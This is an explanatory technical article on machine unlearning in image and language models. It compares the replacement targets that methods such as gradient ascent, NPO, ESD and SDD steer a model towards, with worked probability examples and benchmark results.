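# What an unlearned model should produce in place of the removed concept

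## What unlearning is and why a replacement has to be chosen

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some part of what it learned, such as a fact, a skill or an artist's style. The obvious alternative is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted material, but for large models that costs too much to repeat for every request. An unlearned model still has to produce some picture or reply when a user asks for the removed concept, so anyone who removes a concept also chooses, deliberately or by default, what replaces it. The *replacement target* is the output, or distribution of outputs, that training steers the model towards when a user asks for the removed concept.

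### An artist's style and a private person

Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, imitates named artists on request. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) selected five modern artists whose styles the model reportedly imitates, including Kelly McKernan and Tyler Edlin, and edited the weights so that including an artist's name in a request no longer produced that artist's style. Users can still type the name, so someone might ask an edited model for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh. It might return an ordinary painting of olive trees, a photograph, another painter's version or visual noise. This is why Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, asked what the model should generate instead.

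For text models, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A language model trained on web pages may answer factual questions about this person, who may want that to stop. If the developer complies and somebody then asks where the person was born, the model could say that it does not know, name the wrong town, produce garbled text, or guess as a model would if it had never read the article.

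Privacy is the oldest motive for such removals, and the right to be forgotten in European data-protection law gives it legal force. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 (Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2026), but a court later overturned the fine. Copyright is another motive. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, artists have sued the makers of Stable Diffusion, and Kumari and colleagues say creators should be able to opt out of a model at any time.

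The third motive is to remove dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests, and that attackers bypass refusals with crafted prompts called jailbreaks. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it even when a jailbreak works. The researchers concede that much of this knowledge, especially in computer security, is useful to defenders as well as attackers, and they suggest giving approved professionals access to the unrestricted model.

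Filtering the training data does not avoid the problem. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on data without explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor). When Gandikota and colleagues tested it on 4,703 prompts, they still found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

Researchers disagree about how much the word "unlearning" should cover. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve it for deleting the influence of a precisely listed set of training examples, so that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without them. That definition fixes the replacement as whatever the retrained model, or *never-trained reference*, would output. Many requests do not come with such a list. "Forget Stephen King" might mean his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations,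 and no record of the training files determines which. Somebody has to decide both what the request covers and what the model should produce instead. Most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both kinds of request, but the replacement has to be chosen only when there is no list.

### How the two kinds of model produce an output

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

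$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ grows, so that at the last step almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and a text prompt $c$, and predicts the noise that went in. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)$ and the true $\epsilon$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and takes away the predicted noise a little at a time. (Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image.)

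The same network also makes a prediction for an empty prompt, its *unconditional output*. During generation the program usually combines the two predictions, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)], \qquad s>1$$

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes, and the factor $s$ amplifies it. Removing a style therefore means changing the noise the network predicts when the prompt names that style.

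Given the text so far, a language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training raises the probability of the tokens that follow in the training text. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so making one continuation less likely makes others more likely. Image models have no such simple sum, but the network still has to predict some noise for any prompt.

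### The general objective

Most unlearning methods that adjust weights by training share one form, stated recently in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026):

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $D_f$ is the *forget set*, the examples or prompts whose content the model should lose, and $D_r$ is the *retain set*, on which it should behave as before. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the importance of the retain set relative to the forget set. Xu and colleagues' version has an optional term that penalises moving the model's weights far from their starting values.

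The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss on $D_r$ or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's, which measures how far one probability distribution is from the other. It only preserves the model's behaviour on other material, so the forget loss has to define the replacement target.

Maini and colleagues tested forget losses that differ in whether they specify a replacement. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on the old answers, which makes those answers less likely but doesn't specify what the model should produce instead. A second method puts the replacement in the training data by keeping the questions and swapping each answer for a sentence such as "I do not know the answer". It then applies the ordinary loss with its normal sign.

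For image models, Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a general formula in which the target is a visible term:

$$\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_{\text{removed}}) - \epsilon_0(x_t, c_{\text{target}}) \right\rVert^2$$

Training moves the edited network's noise prediction for the removed prompt, $c_{\text{removed}}$, towards the frozen original network $\epsilon_0$'s prediction for a target prompt, $c_{\text{target}}$. The developer has to choose the target prompt, and might use "artist" if the removed prompt is "Van Gogh".

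In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) call the general objective underspecified. A low score on the forget set can come from real forgetting or from a model that refuses everything, guesses at random or has broken. The choice of replacement also affects other concepts. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased ten visual concepts with the same algorithm and settings, varying only the type of substitute. This changed both how thoroughly the concepts were removed and how much neighbouring concepts were harmed.

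### Benchmarks and yardsticks

The experiments on text repeatedly use three sets of questions. TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns all the pairs and then has to forget some of them. WMDP, by Li and colleagues, contains several thousand four-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry. MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), contains 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and is used to check general knowledge.

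*Leakage* is removed content that a user can still get from the model by asking directly or in another form. With text, researchers usually count how many forget-set questions the model still answers correctly, or compute ROUGE, a score for word overlap with the reference answer. In harder tests, they paraphrase the question, translate it, or briefly retrain the model on other data to see whether the old answers return. *Forced-choice probing* uses multiple-choice questions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A to D and take the most probable letter as its answer, so the model cannot decline to answer.

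To check images for the removed concept, researchers run a classifier on the output or use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, to compare the output with the concept's name. Gandikota and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely an image resembled five real works by an artist.

Lower is not always better on these measures. As Yoon and colleagues note, a retrained model may still give partly correct answers, so zero overlap with the old answer can be a sign of blanket refusal. Good scores can also overstate how well a method has worked. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared unlearned models with a population of retrained ones and found that models that had passed the usual tests on outputs still differed from the retrained ones in their internal representations.

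*Collateral damage* is loss of quality or knowledge that the developer meant to keep. TOFU measures it on the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world, which are increasingly distant from the forget set. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to forget 5% of the data. Its scores fell sharply on the other invented authors, fell less on real authors, and hardly moved on world facts. Testing only general knowledge would have missed most of that harm. For images, the Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of two sets of pictures to detect a loss of quality, and CLIP scores show whether pictures still match their prompts. Kumari and colleagues also check close neighbours of the removed concept, such as other cat breeds after the removal of Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous cat.

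*Detectability* is how easily an observer can tell that a developer has unlearned something from a model, or what that something was. Its measurement is less standardized than that of the other two, and Xu and colleagues devote none of their six proposed dimensions of evidence to it. The closest measure is TOFU's comparison of the unlearned model with a reference model never trained on the forgotten data. For each forgotten question, Maini and colleagues compute a *truth ratio*, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one. They then compare the two models' ratios using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. A low p-value means that the two models are easy to tell apart. None of the four methods tested reached a p-value of 0.05, even when the task was to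 forget only two authors.

An outside user has no reference model for comparison and must judge by the replies, some of which are obviously faulty. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks. One model produced a string of repeated tokens. Another produced a *confabulation*, a fluent invented description that a user who knew nothing about the drug would have no reason to suspect.

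### A toy example

An invented case makes the options easier to compare. A question has four possible replies, and the original model and a never-trained reference give them these probabilities:

| Reply | Original model | Never-trained reference |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Wrong answer A | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answer B | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The reference gives the true answer a probability of 0.10 because a model can guess right without having seen the fact. The truth ratio is the average probability of the two wrong answers divided by the probability of the true answer. It is 0.05/0.85, or about 0.06, for the original model and 0.35/0.10, or 3.5, for the reference. A forced choice removes "I don't know" and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, so the true answer's probability becomes about 0.89 for the original model and 0.125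 for the reference.

Now suppose that training lowers the probability of the true answer from 0.85 to 0.10. The other replies must then gain 0.75 between them. To match the reference, answer A must gain 0.34, answer B 0.26 and "I don't know" 0.15. But all 0.75 could instead go to "I don't know", raising it to 0.80, or to answer A, raising it to 0.81. A test that measures only the probability of the true answer gives all three models the same score, although the first usually guesses, the second usually declines to answer and the third usually asserts answer A, which is false.

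The candidates for the replacement target are these:

| Replacement target | What training steers the model towards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None stated (suppression) | Anything but the old answer | The true birthplace becomes less likely |
| Unconditional output | The prediction for an empty prompt | "Van Gogh" has the effect of no prompt |
| Substitute concept (anchor) | The output for another, chosen concept | "Grumpy Cat" yields an ordinary cat |
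| Random targets | Random labels, noise or internal activations | The name of a hazardous topic sets off random activity inside the network |
| Refusal | An explicit statement of not knowing or not answering | "I do not know the answer" |
| Never-trained reference | The output of a model trained the same way without the forget set | A guess at the birthplace by a model that never saw the article |

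## Suppressing the old answer without naming a new one

The simplest way to unlearn something is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set. That loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so the reversed objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the old answer $y$ after the question $x$. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* the hope that suppressing the old answer roughly reverts the original training and leaves something like the never-trained reference. In practice, the model's output depends on which other answers were already likely.

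### Where the probability goes

A language model computes a score, or *logit*, $z_i$ for each candidate token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For an old answer $y$ and any other candidate $j$, differentiating $\log p_y$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1-p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = -p_j$$

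Gradient ascent moves the logits in the opposite direction. With a step of size $\eta$, the changes are

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,p_j$$

Each wrong answer's logit therefore rises in proportion to its probability, so the most likely wrong answer's logit rises most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, derives the same pattern for any update that lowers a token's probability.

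In the toy example, a step of size 1 changes the four logits by −0.15, +0.06, +0.04 and +0.05. Repeating the step gives these probabilities:

| Reply | Start | After 1 step | After 8 steps | After 12 steps | Never-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.09 | below 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Wrong answer A | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answer B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
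| "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Answer A starts barely more likely than "I don't know" and ends with most of the probability. After eight steps the model happens to be fairly close to the reference, but further training moves it away again. By then the true answer has little probability left to lose, and A gains mainly from the other two replies.

Ren and Sutherland named this the *squeezing effect*. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces their finding that it occurs even without a neural network. In plain logistic regression with several classes, pushing down an already unlikely class moves probability to the most likely one. The table assumes each logit can move freely, but in a real model every weight affects many logits and many prompts, so the pattern is only a tendency.

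### Invented answers and paraphrases

If the most likely alternative to the true birthplace is another town, the model will name that town in a normal sentence, with no sign of doubt. This is a plausible source of confabulation, since training has suppressed the fact but not changed the form of the answer. The most likely alternative can also be a rewording of the true answer, in which case the model leaks the fact.

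Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, give an example from TOFU. The original model answered that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning with negative preference optimization, a refinement of gradient ascent described below, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, so both measures indicated success.

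To measure how common this was, the researchers sampled many replies from the original model, sorted them by probability and had another language model rate their similarity to the old answers. The most probable replies were the most similar. The unlearned model's answers scored only slightly below these in similarity, and much higher than a retrained model's. Early in training, both gradient ascent and its refinement made these likely rewordings more probable. Gradient ascent later destroyed them along with much else, while the refinement preserved them.

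Li and colleagues' remedy is to suppress the model's own most confident answers along with the original one. The gain on TOFU was small. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had to forget 10% of the data, a combined score for forgetting and usefulness rose from 0.63 to 0.64, compared with 0.65 for retraining. The method blocks more of the likely alternatives but still doesn't specify a replacement.

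### Why continued ascent ends in gibberish

Squeezing alone would leave a fluent wrong answer, but longer training often produces worse output. When Li and colleagues asked a model trained with gradient ascent about the professions of another invented author's parents, it repeated "always" over and over. Its probability, ROUGE and truth-ratio scores were all 0.00, which counts as perfect forgetting on the scales they used.

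One cause is that the objective has no minimum. As $p_y$ approaches zero, $\log p_y$ falls without limit, and the push on the old answer's logit, $1-p_y$, grows towards its full size. Training therefore pushes hardest when there is nothing left to remove. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, make the same point by writing the gradient for each token as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

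The factor $1/p$ gives the most weight to tokens the model has already forgotten. Multiplying each token's loss by a power of its probability counteracts that emphasis, and the researchers found that this weighting greatly reduced the harm to other material.

The other cause is that all prompts share the same weights. Wang and colleagues estimated how each update affected forgotten and retained data while Llama 2 7B unlearned 5% of TOFU. The damage to retained data matched the forgetting in size and timing. This damage was greatest in the early layers, which they associate with general knowledge. If these shared changes raise the probability of the same token at every position, the model will repeat it, which would explain the string of "always". *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports a related collapse, in which the output tended towards the most frequent token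 when the training target was recalculated from the changing model. Computing the target once from the original model kept training stable.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed *negative preference optimization* (NPO) to prevent this collapse. They started from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and dropped the preferred answer. The remaining loss is

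$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. By the chain rule, its gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\,\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\,\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}}$$

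At the start the two models are identical, so $W=1$. In the toy example with $\beta=1$, $W$ falls to 0.21 when the true answer's probability reaches 0.10, and to 0.02 when it reaches 0.01. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ no longer falls and NPO becomes gradient ascent. In a simplified logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

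For any one answer, though, NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with decreasing strength. It limits how far the model drifts but does not determine where the probability goes, which is why the reworded answer about English survived.

The 2024 experiments on TOFU are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and scored forgetting by the p-value of TOFU's comparison with a retrained model, counting anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When forgetting 1% of the data, gradient ascent scored highest at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. At 5%, only NPO and its variants passed 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with an added retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's usefulness, and its answers to forgotten questions were wrong but readable. With adjusted weights on the two losses, that version also passed at 50% and 90%.

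Increasing the weight of the retain loss at first improved both forgetting and usefulness. The researchers conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact. If so, part of the replacement comes from the retain set, although nobody has specified that part.

Newer methods have improved on these results. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the 5% task with Llama 3.1 8B and got a p-value of 0.63 for NPO and 0.92 for its own method, which does state a target. It evens out the scores of the most likely tokens at the start of each sensitive phrase. Gradient ascent did badly, but differently than in the "always" example. Llama 2 7B hardly forgot anything, scoring 0.92 for verbatim recall, compared with 1.00 before unlearning and 0.67 after retraining.

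### When forgotten and retained data depend on each other

Unlearning too little and unlearning too much may have the same cause. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that gradient ascent treats the forget set and the retain set as independent, when they are usually related.

Their clearest case is a forget set $F$ drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without it should do about as well on those examples as on any others it has never seen. For a retrained classifier, the probability that accuracy on $F$ and accuracy on the test set differ by at least $\epsilon$ is no more than

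$$2\exp(-2|F|\epsilon^2)$$

For 1,000 forgotten examples and a gap of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%. Gradient ascent is designed to lower performance on the forget set, so if it succeeds, it moves the model away from the retrained one. This argument applies less directly to a request to forget one person, because a retrained model should do badly on facts found only in the forgotten data.

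The researchers therefore also analysed logistic regression with forget sets that were correlated with the retained data but not random. For some forget set sizes, combining gradient ascent on the forgotten data with ordinary training on the retained data moved the model in the opposite direction from retraining. Stopping early does not help then, because even the first step makes things worse.

In tests on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. In some runs the model seemed to forget ten random images without wider damage, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. The researchers attribute this to the loss having no target value. Without one, a developer can't tell when to stop, and the right point may differ between examples.

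A partial remedy is to supply some acceptable answers. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each forgotten example with several "normal" ones. For TOFU, these are the most similar questions and answers in the retain set, or a reply such as "I don't know" if nothing is similar enough. A *smoothing rate* sets the balance between the forgotten and normal examples, and at zero the method is ordinary gradient ascent.

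The gains varied by model. On the task of forgetting 1% of TOFU, the best smoothing rate raised the p-value from 0.05 to 0.40 for OPT-2.7B and from 0.05 to 0.10 for Phi-1.5B, but the p-value stayed at 0.007 for Llama 2 7B. The best rate also differed between models, so the developer still has to tune it.

### Image models

Raising the loss is even less constrained for a diffusion model, because the network can move away from the true noise by predicting almost anything else. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, tested gradient ascent on several image generators. The simplest was a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, a network that turns points in a compressed latent space into pictures. Removing the digit 1 by gradient ascent caused damage well beyond the 1s and raised the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) from 20.7 to 612.3. Alternating gradient ascent with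 ordinary training on the other digits still gave 266.9. After gradient ascent, a similar model of faces produced white images, and a diffusion transformer trained on photographs also lost far more than the chosen class.

Mandal and Gottwald's own method trains on the retained data and adds a penalty that keeps those updates from also affecting the forgotten data. Its basic version doesn't specify a replacement, but most of the 1s became 8s, and others became 3s or 7s, while the distance rose only to 21.8. In the latent space, the region for 1 has its longest border with the region for 8. The nearest neighbour therefore has much the same role as the most likely wrong answer in a language model.

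Removing faces classified as male turned them into faces classified as female. It also gave people broader smiles and more eye make-up, and changed some faces that the classifier had already labelled female. The unlearned model may still have retained some of the removed class. After brief retraining on 20 male faces, it recovered more of the class than a model that had never seen male faces, although this was a single run. With digits, the unlearned model recovered less of the removed class than a model that had never seen it.

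Because of such failures, some methods, such as Heng and Soh's Selective Amnesia, use a chosen surrogate instead of suppression. Reinforcement learning seems to offer another way to avoid choosing a surrogate, since it needs only a score for each finished picture. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies it to FLUX.1 Schnell, a recent image model. The model generates several pictures for each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

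For nudity, part of the score comes from a detector. That part specifies only what must be absent, and the researchers expected that using it alone would ruin the model's other abilities. They therefore added a CLIP score for how well the picture matches the same prompt *without* the removed concept. For objects and artistic styles, this match is the entire erasure score:

$$r = \text{CLIP}(x_0, c^{\top})$$

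Here $x_0$ is the finished picture and $c^{\top}$ is the prompt without the concept. FlowErase-RL therefore specifies an output, but as a description to match rather than an exact prediction to copy. For nudity, GPT-4 wrote the closest harmless version of each prompt.

On the 4,703 prompts used to test Stable Diffusion, the number of exposed body parts fell from 602 to 53. When the researchers removed single objects, a classifier recognised the removed object at under 1% of its original rate and other objects at 98%. Recognition of other objects fell to 71% when they removed five objects together. They also report less variety in the pictures, a common side effect of reinforcement learning.

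### The cost of leaving the target open

A low score for the old answer is weak evidence against leakage, because the model can still express the same fact in similar words. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that when gradient ascent or NPO appears to succeed, it may have redistributed the knowledge rather than removed it.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a damaged model look as if it is admitting ignorance. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to questions on forgotten material, and some models unlearned by gradient-ascent methods chose it often. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate dropped towards chance. The models had been favouring a position on the list, and their general knowledge had largely collapsed.

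Li and colleagues' test on hazardous knowledge gives the clearest comparison of collateral damage. They applied several methods, all with a retain loss, to Zephyr-7B, which initially scored 64% on WMDP's biology questions and 58% on MMLU. Gradient ascent and NPO both cut the biology score to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but lowered MMLU to 43% and 44% respectively. RMU, which steers the model's internal activations towards a random target, reached 29% on biology and kept MMLU at 55%. Their own method, which suppresses likely rewordings, reached 26% and kept MMLU at 54%, also without naming a replacement. Unlearning can therefore leave the target open without heavy damage, but avoiding that damage took extra work to control where the probability went.

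## The unconditional output as the target

Suppression does not specify a replacement because its loss contains only the old answer. An image-generating diffusion model has a candidate, since it has already learned what to predict when the prompt is empty. A developer can train the model to give this unconditional output for the removed prompt, or use it as a reference point and push the output even further from the concept.

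### Classifier-free guidance

The empty-prompt prediction exists because of a sampling technique that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Earlier diffusion models used a separate classifier to get sharper pictures, and its gradient pulled each step towards images that it would give the intended label. Ho and Salimans replaced the classifier by blanking out the label in a random fraction of training examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a label. Text-to-image models do the same with prompts.

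To generate a picture, the sampler uses $\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$, where $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the unconditional prediction and $\epsilon_c$ the prompted one. At $s=1$ this is simply the prompted prediction. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. (Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$ that equals $s-1$.)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a picture $x$ belongs to the prompt $c$ is proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$. A noise prediction approximates the gradient of a log-probability, multiplied by a negative factor, so the difference in brackets approximates the gradient of the log of this ratio, multiplied by the same factor. Subtracting more of this difference from the noisy image makes the picture easier to recognise as $c$. Pictures become more typical of the prompt and less varied as $s$ grows.

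### Two targets in single numbers

The plain version of the unconditional target trains the edited network to make the same prediction for the removed prompt as for an empty one:

$$\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\varnothing\right\rVert^2$$

*Erased Stable Diffusion* (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues used to remove artists' styles, goes further. It aims for a model in which pictures recognisable as the concept are rarer than they are without any prompt:

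$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule and replacing each gradient with the matching noise prediction gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_\varnothing-\eta\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Both predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the plain target again.

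A noise prediction in Stable Diffusion consists of 16,384 numbers, but one is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the unconditional prediction is 0.2 and the prompted prediction is 0.5. With $\eta=1$, the ESD target is $0.2-(0.5-0.2)=-0.1$. The sampler then applies guidance to whatever the edited network predicts:

| Model | Prediction for the removed prompt | After guidance with $s=7.5$ |
|---|---|---|
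| Original | 0.5 | 2.45 |
| Plain unconditional target | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ESD, $\eta=1$ | −0.1 | −2.05 |
| ESD, $\eta=3$ | −0.7 | −6.55 |

With the plain target, the difference in brackets is zero, so guidance has nothing to amplify at any setting. The user gets the kind of generic picture the model produces without a prompt. With ESD, the sampler amplifies a difference that points in the opposite direction. At $\eta=1$, the result lies 2.25 below the unconditional prediction, exactly as far as the original model's result lies above it. The edited model therefore pushes images away from whatever the concept's name used to add, such as Van Gogh's swirling brushwork.

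This arithmetic assumes that the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2. But the same weights produce both predictions, so training one can shift the other. *Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed 100 celebrities from a model and found that images of other celebrities got worse when nothing held the unconditional prediction in place. Every guided image uses that prediction, so a shift in it can affect the image for any prompt. The paper's method, ANT, adds loss terms that keep the prediction at its original value.

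### Why nobody has to choose a substitute

A developer can replace Grumpy Cat with an ordinary cat, but it is less clear what should replace "violence" or "nudity". Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which introduced a method called SDD. The developer supplies only the concept's name. The model generates its own partly denoised training images, and the target is simply its prediction for an empty prompt.

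Kim and colleagues compared SDD with ESD on 5,000 pictures, using prompts made of a country's name and the word "body". A detector found nudity in 74% of the original model's pictures, 14% of those from the better ESD variant and 1.7% of those from SDD. When they removed 20 harmful concepts together, it found nudity in 47% of ESD's pictures and 13% of SDD's. They suggest that ESD does worse here because the directions leading away from several concepts can partly cancel when combined, whereas SDD's target, the unconditional output, has no such direction.

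The comparison does not isolate the effect of the target, though. SDD's final model is a slowly updated average of the weights during training, and SDD trained for 1,500 steps instead of ESD's usual 1,000, although doubling ESD's training changed its pictures little. SDD's pictures also matched ordinary captions slightly less well than ESD's. After the removal of all 20 concepts, SDD had a CLIP score of 0.256, compared with 0.263 for ESD and 0.277 for the original model.

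The empty prompt poorly describes most of what users want. In *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) prompted a model from which SDD had removed "ironman" for a night scene in which Iron Man watches fireworks by a lake. The output lacked both Iron Man and the fireworks, so it would be of little use to someone who had mentioned the character only in passing.

The single-number example suggests why this can happen. Suppose the prompt adds 0.3 to the unconditional prediction, with 0.2 coming from Iron Man and 0.1 from the fireworks. Removing only Iron Man should leave a prediction of 0.3, which guidance turns into 0.95. Treating the whole prompt as empty leaves 0.2. Training uses the concept's name without the fireworks, and for that short prompt a network that ignores only the name makes the same prediction as one that ignores any prompt containing it. Both networks therefore have the same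 loss, and whether the fireworks still appear depends on how the training generalises.

The amount of training matters too. Kim and colleagues asked for Van Gogh's sunflowers after removing his name from the model. The averaged model still painted sunflowers in another style, while the directly trained network produced photographs, losing the medium as well as the style. When training continued long after the concept had disappeared, that network produced geometric patterns and plain backgrounds unrelated to the prompt. This may be because SDD takes its target from the network being trained, so the target can change as the network does.

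Ordinary tests miss this kind of loss because their prompts never mention the removed concept. Ren and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains the concept. They generate a picture from the prompt with the concept and use CLIP to compare it with the prompt that leaves the concept out. Removing one concept can also degrade others. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that a target chosen for each concept does less harm than a fixed one such as the empty prompt.

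### Results for ESD

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD in 2023 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their results depended on which layers they trained. Cross-attention layers carry information from the prompt into the picture. The ESD-x variant trains only these layers, which ties the erasure to the concept's name. ESD-u trains the other layers, which weakens the concept however the user words the request. When they removed Van Gogh with ESD-u, parts of his style also disappeared from pictures in the style of other artists. They therefore used ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity and objects. Kim and colleagues, however, found that ESD-x worked better for nudity. At $\eta=3$, nude figures appeared in 43% of pictures from ESD-u and 14% from ESD-x.

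In the 13-participant rating study on artists' styles, pictures from the original model averaged 3.21 out of 5, slightly above real works by a similar artist. Pictures from ESD-x averaged 1.12. The average for styles that the researchers had not removed fell only to 2.92.

On the 4,703 prompts used to test for nudity, ESD-u reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Raising $\eta$ removed more but did increasing damage to pictures of ordinary objects:

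| $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Fall in recognition of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Removing classes of object was harder. Averaged over ten classes, a classifier recognised the removed object in 13% of pictures, down from 78%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. Churches remained recognisable in 54% of pictures, though ESD had mostly removed their crosses. This suggests that pushing away from a concept first removes its most distinctive features.

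Avoidance can also spoil the picture. ESD pushes away from the concept throughout denoising, both in the early steps that settle the layout and in the later ones that fill in detail. Li and colleagues, who developed ANT, found that ESD often produced visual artifacts when prompted for "cat" after that concept had been removed. They then reversed the guidance in an unedited model partway through generation. Reversing it after about 15 of 50 steps kept the composition but changed the subject, turning a doctor into a model and both old and young people into middle-aged ones. An earlier reversal destroyed the structure, and a later one altered only details. Avoidance specifies what to move away from but not a replacement, such as a middle-aged person, so the model's other knowledge determines what appears.

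ANT therefore trains the network to approach the concept as usual in the early steps and to avoid it only in the later ones. Applying ESD's loss only to the later steps did not work well enough, probably because all steps share the same weights.

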